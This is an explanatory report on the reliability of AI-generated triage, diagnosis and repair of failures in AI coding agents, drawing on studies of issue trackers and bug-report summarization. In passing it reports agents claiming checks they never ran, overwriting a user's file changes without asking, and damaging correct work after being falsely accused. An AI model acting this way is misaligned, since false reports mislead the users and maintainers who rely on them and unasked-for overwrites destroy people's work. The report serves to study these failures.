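# Reliability of AI-generated triage and repair advice for AI failures

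## What triage of an AI failure involves and how it goes wrong

In software maintenance, triage means sorting incoming failure reports by type, urgency, and who should handle them, and identifying duplicates. Diagnosis and repair come next. Software teams now give parts of this work to language models, including when the failed software itself runs on a language model. The reliability of the result depends a good deal on which step the model performed and what it was given to read.

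Many of the AI systems that fail in this way are agents. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, such as a file editor or a command line, and acts on the results. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, divide an agent into the model, which generates the next response or action, and the harness, the ordinary code around it. The harness builds the prompts, interprets the model's output, runs the tools and manages the context, which is the text available to the model at a given moment. The transcript, also called a trace, trajectory or log, is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that many agent failures are visible only in the transcript. An agent can fail without any error message, and a wrong decision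 at step 7 may have no visible effect until step 50.

### One report from filing to fix

The report below is invented, and the rest of this section uses it as its example.

> In this invented report, a coding agent was renaming a configuration option in twelve files. After it had saved edits to seven, the harness compressed the conversation to free up space. The compressed version contained the task but none of the seven edits. The agent then made a new plan and started again at the first file. No error message appeared.

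Chen and colleagues found a real case in issue 5957 on the public tracker of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent had edited several files of a Java project when the harness shortened its context and dropped the edits from it. The agent then made a new plan and waited for the user.

Suppose that after the invented report, the maintainers find a line in the harness that deletes the records of file edits just before compression, and that removing the line ends the failure. That line is the root cause, meaning the fault whose removal would have prevented the failure, and the repeated work is a symptom of it.

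*Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* (Torun, Demircan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bug report is conventionally handled. Someone reproduces the failure, classifies it, checks that it is a genuine defect and assigns it to a developer. The developer finds the faulty code and writes a patch, which a reviewer and a tester check. Duplicate detection can help at several stages. The paper proposes using language models for almost every step, with human supervision, and several steps already have working tools.

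Triage includes summarizing the failure. In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026) gave the model Llama 3.2 the text of Mozilla bug reports and asked for sections on steps to reproduce, actual behavior and expected behavior. They instructed the model not to invent anything and to write "Not specified" where the report had no information. When an agent fails, the text to summarize is often its transcript. Docent, a tool from the research organization Transluce, summarizes, clusters and searches transcripts. According to Huo and colleagues, a long transcript can exceed 100,000 tokens (word fragments), most of them irrelevant to any given failure, so a summary has to leave out nearly everything but keep the few lines that matter.

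**Label.** *TianoForge* (2026) describes a triage script for a firmware project in which a language model detects invalid reports and duplicates, sets priorities and picks a developer. The script represents each bug by its title, package, type, priority, comments and state. On the code-hosting site GitHub, agents can label, type, assign and close issues. A preview that GitHub (2026) announced in July adds a stated reason and a confidence level to each change. High-confidence changes take effect automatically and the others wait for a person, but review is optional and an agent with the right permissions can skip it. OpenAI's *Issue Labeler*, an automated workflow, has Codex choose labels for new issues in the Codex repository, including complaints about Codex itself. The invented report belongs under something like "context management". A label such as "model quality" would send it to people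 who cannot fix it.

GitHub checks for duplicates while a user is still filling in the form for a new issue, and shows up to three existing issues that might match. It introduced this feature in June (*Detecting Duplicate Issues*, 2026). Agent failures are hard to match by their descriptions. Another user might report the same bug as "agent starts over for no reason" without mentioning compression, and a third might use the same words for a crash.

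**Root cause.** Inputs differ most at this step. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CloudIR-Bench*, asked eight models to name the causes of cloud outages from an incident's title and a short summary, which GPT-4.1 had written from the incident report. The models received no logs or source code. Engine, a LangChain product for teams that run agents, uses much more information. According to LangChain's *Engine overview*, it looks for recurring problems in transcripts, diagnoses each one using those transcripts and the connected source code, and proposes a fix as a pull request (a change that waits for someone's approval). VentureBeat's *LangSmith Engine closes the agent debugging loop automatically* reports that its signals include explicit errors, failed automatic evaluations and negative user feedback, and that the human's role is at the approval step. Such tools are not yet the norm. Manglik,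 Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, call the diagnosis of agent failures "largely manual", with people reading a small sample of transcripts, forming a hypothesis and trying again.

A **mitigation** stops or limits the harm, whether or not it removes the cause. In the invented report, the maintainers could tell users to rename the option in batches small enough to avoid compression, though the faulty line would remain.

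**Repair and verification.** The repair changes the harness so that the edit records survive. To verify it, someone has to rerun the twelve-file task more than once, because a model's output varies between runs and a single success may be luck. A patch can also pass the tests without being correct. Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, and correct if it also does what the developers' own fix does. For example, if the only test is that the agent finishes twelve files, a patch that switches compression off would pass, but the agent would then run out of space on a task with two hundred files.

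### Five kinds of error

A faithful summary of the invented report might read: "The agent had edited seven files in a twelve-file task when the harness compressed the conversation. The compressed version left out those edits, and the agent then restarted the task. No error appeared." The table gives one example of each kind of faulty output for the same report.

| Error | Definition | Faulty output (invented) | What is wrong with it |
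|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A statement that the available evidence does not support | "The harness ran out of memory during compression, and the agent started over." | Nothing in the report points to a memory problem. |
| Omission | A relevant fact that the summary or diagnosis leaves out | "The agent was renaming an option in twelve files. After seven edits it made a new plan and began again at the first file. No error appeared." | Every sentence is true, but the compression is missing. |
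| Generic advice | Advice that would fit many failures equally well and so does not help to fix this one | "Update to the latest version, check the configuration and review the logs." | It would suit almost any bug. |
| Misattribution | Blame on the wrong component, agent, step or cause | "The model lost track of a long task. The fault is in the model, not the harness." | The harness had removed the information that the model needed. |
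| Irrelevant fix | A fix that is sound for some other failure but does not apply to this one | "Write each edit to disk at once, so that a crash cannot destroy it." | There was no crash, and the edits were already in the files. |

A single error rate would hide most of this. A checker who looked only for false statements would pass both the generic advice and the incomplete summary. But a developer who had only the incomplete summary would have no reason to look at compression, where the bug is.

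These errors also need different checks. A reader can catch a fabrication by comparing each statement with the report. Omissions take more work to catch, because someone must first decide which facts in the report matter. A crude but useful test for generic advice is whether it fits an unrelated report just as well. Identifying a misattribution requires knowing the true cause, and in agents even experts may disagree about it, because some bugs occur only when the model gives a particular response and the harness mishandles it. An irrelevant fix may look sensible until someone applies it and runs the agent again.

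A wrong diagnosis often leads to a wrong fix. If the diagnosis blames the model when the fault is in the compressed text it was given, the natural fix is to buy a stronger model, which would receive the same defective text. Huo and colleagues note that an agent given too vague a diagnosis lacks the information to do better on a retry, although feedback that is too specific may not carry over to related failures.

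Published figures are hard to compare because researchers use the word "hallucination" for different sets of these errors. Nirujan and colleagues include both missing and invented content. In their first sample, of 80 Mozilla reports, 47.9% of the summary segments were incomplete and 12.3% contained fabrications, for a combined rate of about 60% that could be mistaken for the rate of fabrication alone. Tran and colleagues use the word for factual errors and have separate labels for faulty reasoning and for abstention, where a model declines to give a diagnosis because the evidence is insufficient. They have no label for generic advice, though they note that it is common.

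*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "hallucination" most broadly. It studied repairs to ordinary Java programs by three models, including GPT-5, and applied the term to any patch or intermediate result not faithfully grounded in the available evidence. This includes patches that fail to compile and patches aimed at the wrong place. Wrong causal location, listed in the table as misattribution, accounted for 45.9% of the repair hallucinations in the patches checked by hand.

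### Precision, recall and scores that compare words

Studies of labeling usually report precision, recall and F1. Suppose 20 of 100 reports concern context compression. A model labels 25 of the reports "compression", and 15 of those labels are right.

- Precision is the share of the model's labels that are right: 15/25 = 0.60.
- Recall is the share of the real cases that the model found: 15/20 = 0.75.
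- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.90/1.35, or about 0.67.

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A model that put the label on all 100 reports would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.20, so its F1 would be 0.33. Accuracy can be high even when a model never uses the label, since it would still be right about 80 of the 100 reports. When there are many labels, some studies report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one.

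The same arithmetic works for summaries if one counts facts instead of labels. The invented report contains six facts: the twelve-file task, the seven saved edits, the compression, the absence of the edits from the compressed version, the restart, and the lack of an error message. The incomplete summary in the table includes four of them and adds nothing false, so its precision is 1.0, its recall is 0.67 and its F1 is 0.80. It scores this well despite omitting the only two facts that point to the cause, because recall counts all facts equally unless someone weights them by importance.

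Diagnoses in free text are harder to score, so many studies compare the model's wording with a reference answer. BLEU counts the short runs of words that two texts share. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. For the invented bug, two diagnoses could be compared with this reference: "The agent repeated finished edits because the harness discarded edit records during compression."

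- "The agent repeated finished edits because the model ignored edit records during compression." This is wrong, and it shares 11 of its 13 words with the reference, in the same order.
- "Compaction drops the log of changed files, so the model starts over." This is right, and the only word it shares with the reference is "the", twice.

On ROUGE-L, the wrong diagnosis gets about 0.85 and the right one 0.16. The example is contrived, but the pattern occurs in real data. Tran and colleagues observe that descriptions of causes often take the form "A due to B", where A is the visible consequence and B the cause. A model can copy A from the incident summary and guess at B, and in one cloud incident a wrong, generic diagnosis scored well for that reason. Scores that compare meaning instead of exact words, such as BERTScore, penalize paraphrase less, but they still measure resemblance, and "the model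 ignored the records" closely resembles "the harness discarded the records". Confirming a diagnosis requires a person who knows the true cause or a repair that works.

### Direct and indirect evidence

The most useful evidence is direct, and comes from tests in which an AI system diagnoses or repairs another AI system's failure and someone checks the outcome. Tests in which an AI system diagnoses failures in ordinary software, including those by Nirujan, Tran, Cai and their colleagues, provide indirect evidence. Studies in which people classify agent bugs by hand, as Chen and colleagues did, show which bugs occur but not how well a model would diagnose them. Product documentation, such as LangChain's, establishes that a tool exists and what it reads, but not how accurate it is.

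Running a repair and comparing it with the developers' fix gives stronger evidence than having a person judge a diagnosis by reading it, and both give stronger evidence than a word-overlap score. A careful indirect study can therefore provide better evidence than a careless direct one. Failure rates also depend on the model and the material it was given. A figure for Llama 3.2 given only a report is weak evidence of how a newer model would perform with the full transcript and the source code.

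Results from ordinary software probably overstate somewhat how well models diagnose and repair agent failures. Cai and colleagues worked with 832 known bugs in Java programs, each with tests that expose it, whereas an agent may fail on one run without recording an error and succeed on the next with identical input. But a transcript often includes the agent's reasoning in plain language, which no crash log does, and that may make some agent failures easier to trace. Direct evidence is scarcest for the errors that are hardest to count, as no known study measures both fabrication and generic advice in what models write about bug reports on AI systems.

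## What issue trackers show about failures in AI agents

Chen and colleagues use the term agent-reactive bugs for failures that need both a particular model response and a harness that mishandles it. In a July 2026 study, they searched for such bugs in the public issue trackers of two agents, Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, and two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. People diagnosed all the reported failures, so the study shows what an AI triager would have to deal with, but not how well it would do.

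### From 32,373 issues to 255 bugs

The researchers downloaded all 32,373 issues opened up to April 2026. Keyword filters removed feature requests, questions and other issues that weren't bug reports, leaving 18,161. They then removed bugs that occur before any call to a model, such as failed installations, leaving 11,288. The researchers kept the 3,037 with enough discussion to judge. Two of the researchers read these and found 255 (8.4%) in which the failure depended on a specific model response.

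That 8.4% is a share of much-discussed issues, so it is weak evidence of how common such bugs are among all agent failures. The discussion filter removed 73% of the issues that reached it, and it was stricter for some projects than for others. A Codex or Gemini-CLI issue needed either a linked pull request or three commenters besides the reporter. A CrewAI issue needed a linked pull request and one such commenter. A LangChain issue needed a linked pull request and three such commenters, so a bug that nobody had tried to fix was excluded however many people commented on it. Checking of the labels was also limited. Both authors labeled samples totaling 5% of the issues to build the categories, then divided the other 95% between them. They discussed conflicting or uncertain cases but give no agreement score.

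### Symptoms and the responses that trigger them

The most common symptom was a silent error, in which the agent produces a wrong result with no exception or warning. The other symptoms are easier to notice. A crash ends the session or makes it unusable, and an output error replaces the normal reply with an error message. In a retry loop, the agent repeats much the same action without progress, and in a hang, it stops responding.

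| Symptom | Codex | Gemini-CLI | LangChain | CrewAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent error | 56 | 33 | 5 | 14 | 108 |
| Crash | 2 | 23 | 37 | 9 | 71 |
| Error in the output | 6 | 14 | 2 | 12 | 34 |
| Retry loop | 11 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 33 |
| Hang | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 82 | 90 | 47 | 36 | 255 |

Silent errors make up 68% of the Codex bugs, while crashes make up 79% of the LangChain bugs. Chen and colleagues suggest that Codex and Gemini-CLI have fewer format clashes because their makers designed each harness alongside its default models, whereas LangChain users connect many different models to the same parsers. In LangChain issue 1358, which drew the most reactions and comments in the sample, the model flan-t5-xl replied conversationally, and the parser raised an exception because it expected markers such as "Action:". LangChain's stricter entry rule may also explain part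 of the gap, if people are more likely to attempt a fix for a crash than for a vague complaint.

The researchers also sorted the bugs by the model behavior that triggered them. The last two columns of the table below give the number of issues where developers merged a change to the harness and the number where they blamed the model.

| Triggering behavior | What happens | Issues | Most common symptom | Harness change | Model blamed |
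|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instruction non-compliance | The model ignores an instruction but its output is well formed | 67 | Silent error (54) | 11 | 22 |
| Unexpected tool arguments | The model calls a real tool with a value the harness cannot handle | 62 | Crash (19), retry loop (19) | 22 | 5 |
| Message template conflict | The output does not fit the format the parser expects | 49 | Crash (21) | 18 | 5 |
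| Immature harness interface | The model takes a valid action that the harness cannot carry through | 23 | Crash (13) | 2 | 0 |
| Statement fabrication | The model claims something that did not happen | 20 | Silent error (18) | 1 | 5 |
| Empty response | The model returns nothing | 12 | Error in the output (5) | 1 | 1 |
| Context overflow | Long messages or tool results fill the context | 11 | Crash (6) | 2 | 1 |
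| Tool hallucination | The model uses a tool or argument name that does not exist | 11 | Crash (6) | 5 | 0 |

The same trigger can produce different symptoms in different projects. When a model supplies a bad tool argument, LangChain often passes the Python exception straight through, and 11 of its 12 bugs with this trigger were crashes. Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the model so it can try again, and 13 of its 29 bugs with this trigger became retry loops. CrewAI tends to show the raw error as output. An AI triager that guessed the trigger from the symptom would need a different rule for each project.

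Other researchers have reached rather different results from similar trackers, mostly because they included different reports. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) classified 3,864 closed bugs in Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without requiring that the reports had drawn much discussion. Claude Code accounted for 2,343 of them, although Chen and colleagues had given it as an example of an agent that is closed-source or has no public tracker. Failed connections to outside services and similar integration errors caused 21.4% of the bugs, configuration and setup 15.9%, and "AI logic and behavior" only 10.0%. The last figure is low partly because the researchers do not normally count a model's wrong output as a bug unless it is consistently wrong.

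Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, studied 409 bugs in five frameworks, including LangChain and CrewAI. They included only bugs that were fixed in the framework itself, and excluded cases in which the agent failed at its task while the code worked as intended. Crashes and other explicit errors made up 54% of the bugs, and unexpected output 10%. A triage tool tested on these bugs would usually have an error message to start from, but on the Codex bugs in the July study it usually would not.

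### Two silent errors

In Codex issue 5957, compression dropped the agent's edits to a Java project from its context. Diagnosing this failure first requires showing that the edits existed and that the compressed context left them out. That requires the conversation before compression, the text that replaced it, and the state of the files. According to Chen and colleagues, the issue had enough information to connect the agent's restart with the missing edits.

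It is less clear why the edits were missing. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), a report by OpenAI's Codex team on complaints of declining quality, explains that the harness prompts the model to summarize the conversation, clears the context, and starts again with the summary as the first message. So the model may have summarized badly, or the harness may have given it poor instructions. Telling these apart would require the summarizing prompt and several reruns of the same compression, preferably with a second model as well. The published account of the issue mentions neither. In its own tests, the Codex team found that performance fell as the number of compressions in a session rose, and it changed the harness to avoid summarizing summaries.

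A user describes much the same failure in *Automatic compaction does not trigger task-state recovery*, a post on OpenAI's forum. When the user told Codex to review its earlier work, it could reconstruct the state of the task from the files and history and carry on correctly. A harness that required such a review after every compression might therefore fix the problem whether the prompt or the model had caused it, so a successful fix would not reveal the cause. According to *08 context compaction and memory*, a page on a personal website about Codex, models from GPT-5.2-Codex onward use a compression path that returns an encrypted summary. If that is right, users of these models cannot inspect the summary or attach a readable copy to a bug report.

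Diagnosing Codex issue 6562 requires different evidence: the agent's claims, the tool-call log and the permission settings. Chen and colleagues use all three in their account. The agent said it had started the project's development server, opened the browser's developer tools, cleared the network log and inspected a request's contents. However, the user had never given it access to the relevant tools, and the harness had no record of the calls. This is enough to conclude that the agent never ran the checks, but not to explain why the model invented them.

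An AI triager could easily get this case wrong without inventing anything. If it summarized the agent's final message faithfully, it would report that the agent had verified the work. A checker comparing that summary with the message would find no fabrication, because the false statement was already in the message. To catch the error, the triager has to notice that something is missing from the log, and that means little if the log is incomplete. In 12 of the 409 framework bugs that Zhang, Zhang and Tan examined, the symptom was an incomplete or incorrect trace. In one of them, AutoGen issue 6531, the log of a model call omitted the list of tools available to the model, which is the kind of information needed to diagnose issue 6562.

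Neither failure is unique. The 3,864 bugs in the study by Zhang, Dai and colleagues include 45 reports of a tool claiming to have done something it had not and 38 of compression removing critical information, each about 1% of the total. The true rates are probably higher, because users can't report errors they don't notice.

### Who should fix it

Chen and colleagues also recorded where users and developers thought each of the 255 bugs should be fixed. Users complained about the harness or submitted a change to it in 168 issues (66%), and blamed the model alone in only 7. Developers merged a harness change in 62 issues and blamed the model in 39. They took part in another 116 without deciding where the fix belonged, and no human developer took part in the remaining 38. Users wrote pull requests for 114 of the issues, and developers merged 43 of those.

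Users and developers openly disagreed in 19 issues, with the user asking for a harness change and the developer blaming the model. These were only 7% of all issues, but about half of those in which developers blamed the model. Ten of the 19 involved an agent ignoring instructions. In Codex issue 5807, for example, the agent overwrote a user's changes to a file without asking. The user suggested that the harness record each file's version and check it before applying an edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level."

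In Codex issue 10828, the agent wrote that it was continuing and would return once the work was complete, then did nothing more. OpenAI explains in its description of the Codex loop that every turn ends with an assistant message, which signals that the agent has finished, so the promise to continue in effect stopped the work. A user wanted the program to report whenever a run stopped unexpectedly, and the developer answered that little could be done except improve the model through training. The developer has a point, because the harness would need some way to tell a promise from a final report. But a plain notice at the end of every turn would not require that distinction, and it would have shown the user that nothing was running.

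Where people put a fix also depends on what they can change. OpenAI trains the models that Codex uses by default, so Codex's developers can propose a model fix, while someone building an agent on another company's model usually cannot. *SelfHeal* (Islam, Raza and Wardat, 2026) examined fixes for 930 agent bugs from forums and GitHub, and found that replacing a software module was often more common than replacing the model. Only 5–7% of the fixes changed a prompt. These figures show what worked for the people making the repairs, which is weak evidence of where the original faults were.

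Sometimes neither the user nor the triager can tell from an issue where the fault is. Users told OpenAI that Codex had switched languages in the middle of a sentence. Tibo reports that the team traced this to a bug in constrained sampling, the code that limits which tokens the model may produce next. The bug, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, looked like a clear case of the model misbehaving. OpenAI's engineers could investigate such complaints by following a conversation through internal systems down to the hardware it ran on. An outside triager, human or AI, would have had little more than the strange sentence to work from.

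### What counts as a correct diagnosis

An AI diagnosis of an agent-reactive bug is hard to grade as right or wrong because the bug can have two root causes. Either a different response from the model or better handling by the harness would have prevented it.

The result of swapping one component and rerunning the task can depend on which model and harness are paired. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran four harnesses with several models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview and Kimi K2.7, and collected 52,168 transcripts. The ranking of the harnesses changed with the model and with the benchmark. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports how often agents damage correct work after someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. Grok-4.5 did so in 27.3% of cases with the Claude Code harness and 43.1% with the OpenCode harness, while the rate for GPT-5.6-Sol stayed between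 47.9% and 49.9% in all four harnesses tested. Someone who swapped harnesses would therefore conclude that the harness mattered a great deal if the model were Grok, but hardly at all if it were GPT.

Issue trackers do not give a neutral answer either. Chen and colleagues counted a merged harness change as a harness fix even if a developer had also blamed the model in the comments, so their label records where the change was made. A test that treated the developers' position as correct would penalize an AI for recommending file-version checks for issue 5807, while a test based on the user's proposal would reward it. Keeping only the 101 issues in which developers took a clear position would discard 60% of the sample. It would keep about half of the ignored-instruction bugs, but only 2 of the 23 in which the harness failed to carry through a valid action.

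The list of permitted answers can also bias the result. One prompt in *Co-Harness* (2026) has a model choose the root cause of a failed run from six options. Five are harness problems, such as an ambiguous prompt or a faulty tool description, and the sixth is "agent_error". None of the options lets the model abstain. The answer format also calls for a part of the harness and a suggested change to its settings, even when the model chooses "agent_error". This suits a system meant to improve harnesses, but the answers would be poor evidence of how often harnesses cause failures.

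Human labels can also be biased toward the AI's answer. Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also titled *When Agents Fail*, built an agent that labels posts about agent bugs. For posts from the Hugging Face forums, the person who checked the human labels could also see the agent's labels before choosing the final ones. They could reject both, but seeing the agent's labels first could still have raised the measured agreement between the agent and the humans.

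A fairer test would put less weight on which component the diagnosis blames. It could score whether the diagnosis identifies the model's response, what the harness did with it, and the evidence for each. For issue 5957, a diagnosis that identified the edits missing from the compressed summary would then get most of the credit, whether it blamed the summarizing prompt or the model that wrote the summary. A diagnosis that stated only that the model struggles with long tasks would get very little.

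## Hand-checked summaries, labels and replies to bug reports

Before anyone diagnoses a failure, someone usually has to summarize the report, label it, compare it with older ones and sometimes reply to the person who filed it. Researchers have tried language models on all four tasks, mostly with reports about ordinary software such as browsers and JavaScript packages. The models range from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and the older results are weak evidence about current systems.

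### Summaries of Mozilla reports

In their May 2026 study, Nirujan and colleagues selected 80 Mozilla reports that did not follow the standard template and had Llama 3.2 summarize them. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and limited the summaries to either 180 or 90 tokens (very roughly 135 or 70 words). Three of the researchers independently labeled each summary as supported, incomplete or fabricated. Their agreement was high, at 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they resolved disagreements by discussion. As noted earlier, they found 47.9% of the summaries incomplete and 12.3% fabricated, even though the model had been told not to invent anything. About 40% were supported.

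The paper's abstract gives these figures as shares of the 80 summaries, while its main text gives them as shares of summary segments. Segments are more likely, because no whole number out of 80 comes to 47.9%, while 230 and 59 out of 480 match both figures. There would be 480 segments if the model had summarized every report at both lengths in three sections. If so, at least 60% of the whole summaries contained a fault, and probably more, since one bad section is enough to make a summary faulty.

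Some of the omissions may be due to the length limit, because 90 tokens is very little for a long report. The model was also small. The paper doesn't give its size, but *Can We Enhance Bug Report Quality Using LLMs?* (Acharya and Ginde, 2025), an earlier study that shares an author, used the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. That study trained three open models to turn casual reports into structured ones. Llama 3.2 scored 63% on a measure of report quality, against 77% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and 75% for ChatGPT-4o, which received three examples but no extra training. The measure rates structure and wording, so a well-written fabrication could still score well. But the gap between Llama 3.2 and the other two models is a reason not to apply the Mozilla error rates to larger models.

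### A detector trained on artificial errors

Nirujan and colleagues also trained models to detect faulty summaries. Hand-labeled examples are expensive, so they made artificial ones. They took well-structured Mozilla reports, had the model Mistral-7B rewrite each as an unstructured paragraph, and treated the original report as a correct summary of that paragraph. They had a language model corrupt one section in about half of these summaries (3,800) by adding a false detail, removing a fact or changing the order of the steps. The detector had to predict whether a summary contained an error, which section it was in and what kind it was.

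The best detector was a Ministral-3B model fine-tuned on these examples. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.89 at telling faulty summaries from sound ones. The best score from prompting alone was 0.68, also from Ministral-3B. The researchers prompted only models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, so a much larger model might not need fine-tuning.

The detector correctly labeled 95% of the added details and 89% of the reordered steps, but only 38% of the removed facts. Omissions are harder for both programs and readers to catch because a removed fact leaves no trace in the summary. The detector also has to recognize facts that the summary only implies. Of its 163 wrong predictions, 86 involved facts removed from the sections on actual or expected behavior.

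This weakness matters more in practice than it does in the overall score. The artificial data contained 1,684 additions and 1,683 removals, but in the hand-checked summaries incomplete segments were nearly four times as common as fabricated ones. If the detector did as well on 230 incomplete and 59 fabricated segments as it did on the artificial errors, it would correctly label 88 of the incomplete segments and 56 of the fabricated ones, which together make up about half of all the faults.

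Even that may be optimistic, because a model told to remove a fact may delete a whole sentence, while a model writing a summary may replace an exact error message with a vague phrase, which is harder to notice. The researchers leave validation on hand-labeled, real-world data to future work, so nobody yet knows how well the detector performs on errors a model makes without being told to.

They also suggest that the errors arise from differences in attention, the mechanism by which a model weights each token in relation to the others. In five models, including BERT and RoBERTa, the section on expected behavior received the most attention and the steps to reproduce the least. The researchers conclude that sections with less attention are more prone to hallucination. However, none of these five models wrote the summaries, and the researchers report no calculation relating attention to the hand-labeled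 errors.

Their measure also favors short sections. For a section *S* of *n* tokens, it averages the attention weights *A* between all pairs of tokens in the section:

Attn(*S*) = (1/*n*²) × Σ *A*[*i*, *j*], summed over all *i* and *j* in *S*

Each token's weights add up to 1 across the whole report, so the sum for a section of *n* tokens cannot exceed *n*, and its score cannot exceed 1/*n*. A section of 10 tokens can score up to 0.10, and a section of 60 tokens at most 0.017. Expected behavior is often a single sentence and the steps are a list, so length alone could produce the reported ranking. A real test would measure attention in Llama 3.2 while it writes, and compare error rates between sections of similar length. The researchers instead used the ranking to decide where to put the artificial errors, and put the most in the steps to reproduce.

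### An early test of chatbot answers

Developers also ask chatbots about bug reports. In *ChatGPT Inaccuracy Mitigation during Technical Report Understanding*, Tamanna, Uddin and colleagues (2024) wrote 412 questions about 80 long or technical issues from Elasticsearch, a search engine, and OpenJ9, which runs Java programs. GPT-3.5, using a search system that retrieved the relevant reports, answered 36.4% of the questions correctly. It answered 49.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, about the same as guessing.

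The researchers read all 262 wrong answers. They attributed 42.7% to trouble with technical content such as stack traces, the lists of function calls that a program prints when it crashes. They attributed the other 57.3% to missed context. For example, the model answered that the database did not specify which team was responsible for an issue. It had used the list of assignees, but the project records teams in its labels. Some answers were uninformative rather than false. When the researchers asked where in the code an exception had occurred, the model answered that it occurred in the body of the issue.

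Their remedy, CHIME, parses stack traces into separate fields, rewrites vague questions, and checks each answer by asking follow-up and reworded questions. It raised the score to 66.7%. Of the remaining errors, 60.6% were failures to retrieve the right data and 27% were faulty inferences. A program graded the answers, accepting a summary if its meaning was similar enough to the reference. The researchers set the similarity threshold at the value that gave the highest accuracy, and they describe hand-checking only the answers the program had marked wrong. Any wrong answers it accepted would have raised the scores unnoticed. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the kinds of error are still worth checking for.

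### Labels

How accurately a model labels reports depends heavily on what the label means. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used GLM 5.3, a recent Chinese model, to separate bug reports from feature requests and questions among 171,819 issues in 101 open-source projects. Three reviewers examined 500 of the labeled reports and agreed with every label. However, they were checking labels already assigned, which makes agreement more likely. The task was also fairly easy, because a report counted as a bug report if it described a possible defect, even if the maintainers later decided there was none.

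Telling whether a bug is real and where it comes from is harder. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez, 2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek R1, on 428 closed issues from JavaScript packages. The models had to classify each issue as a bug in the package itself, a bug caused by something outside it, or not a bug. The best combination of model and prompt scored 81.5%, compared with 50% for always answering "not a bug".

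The models did worst on bugs with an outside cause, such as a changed dependency, and mislabeled 50.6% of them across all the models and prompts. They often identified the right label first and then rejected it. Agent developers similarly have to decide whether a bug has an outside cause when a harness crashes on the output of another company's model.

When Gupta and colleagues asked the models first whether the bug was real and only then where it came from, the best accuracy rose to 82.7% (354 of the 428 issues, up from 349). Judging from the numbers of correct labels, they scored this procedure on the same issues whose errors they had used to design it, so the gain of five may not carry over to new issues. The models also read the whole discussion, with the maintainers' comments repeated in a separate section, and a maintainer may already have stated the cause. The result is useful for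 cleaning up old records, but it probably overstates how well the same models would label a report that has just arrived.

Models do badly when they can make up their own labels. In *LabelMate*, Johnston, Noei and colleagues (2026) let Llama 3.1 8B label 13,210 issues freely. It produced 8,020 different labels and used 62% of them only once. The researchers then merged the labels that several models had proposed into a list of 275. They gave the labeling model only the labels on this list that similar past issues had, and they report an accuracy of 89.84%. The grader was another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which had also helped build the collection of past labels, so its biases could have influenced both the answers and the grades.

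Other high scores also need a closer look. *Applying Large Language Models to Issue Classification* (2025) reports precision above 98%, recall of 97% and an F1 of 90% in some individual repositories. These must be the best values from different cases, because 98% precision and 97% recall would give an F1 of about 97.5%. In *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025), a model sorted issues by quality with a precision of 83.12% against the first round of human labels. Its precision rose to 88.75% after the researchers reassessed some of the issues without looking at the model's predictions, so uncertainty in the human labels moved the score by more than five points.

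### Duplicates

Finding similar reports is one of the tasks developers most want help with. In a survey of 47 software practitioners by Tamanna and colleagues, 83% rated it useful. There is little evidence on accuracy. In their test, GPT-3.5 correctly answered 9 of 40 questions that involved several issues, such as whether two reports were alike, and 17 with CHIME. These results are at best a rough indication of how hard it is to compare reports, because the model is old and not all the questions were about duplicates.

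Tests of duplicate detection also need reliable records of which reports are duplicates. *Automated Root-Cause Subclassification and No-Code Fix Generation for Invalid Bug Reports* (Gön, Dinç and colleagues, 2026) examined 302 closed reports from the Brave browser, after excluding everything the project had labeled a duplicate, and still found two duplicates. In issue 24089, a contributor asked whether the report duplicated an earlier one and the person who filed it agreed, but the only label for its closure was "invalid". A test based on Brave's labels would count that match as an error if a model found it. A wrong match wastes a minute of a user's time when it is only a suggestion, but it can hide a new bug when a bot closes the report as a duplicate.

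### Replies that need no code change

Many bug reports can be resolved with a reply alone. The user may need to change a setting, install a newer version or learn that the behavior is intended. Gön and colleagues call such answers no-code fixes, and tested whether models could write them for reports that Brave's developers had closed as invalid. The researchers found 159 reports with a reply that had apparently worked, because the reporter confirmed it or someone closed the issue without objection. Six models each wrote three replies to every report, using its title and text. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each reply by comparing it with the one that had apparently worked.

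GPT-5.4 succeeded in 64.9% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 63.1%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 58.4% and MiniMax M2.7 in 42.9%. Web search raised Gemini's score to 68.9%, the highest in the study, but lowered that of Kimi K2.5 from 60.9% to 43.1%. The models searched the live web long after the reports were filed and could find fixes and explanations published since, so the researchers treat the scores with web search as an upper bound.

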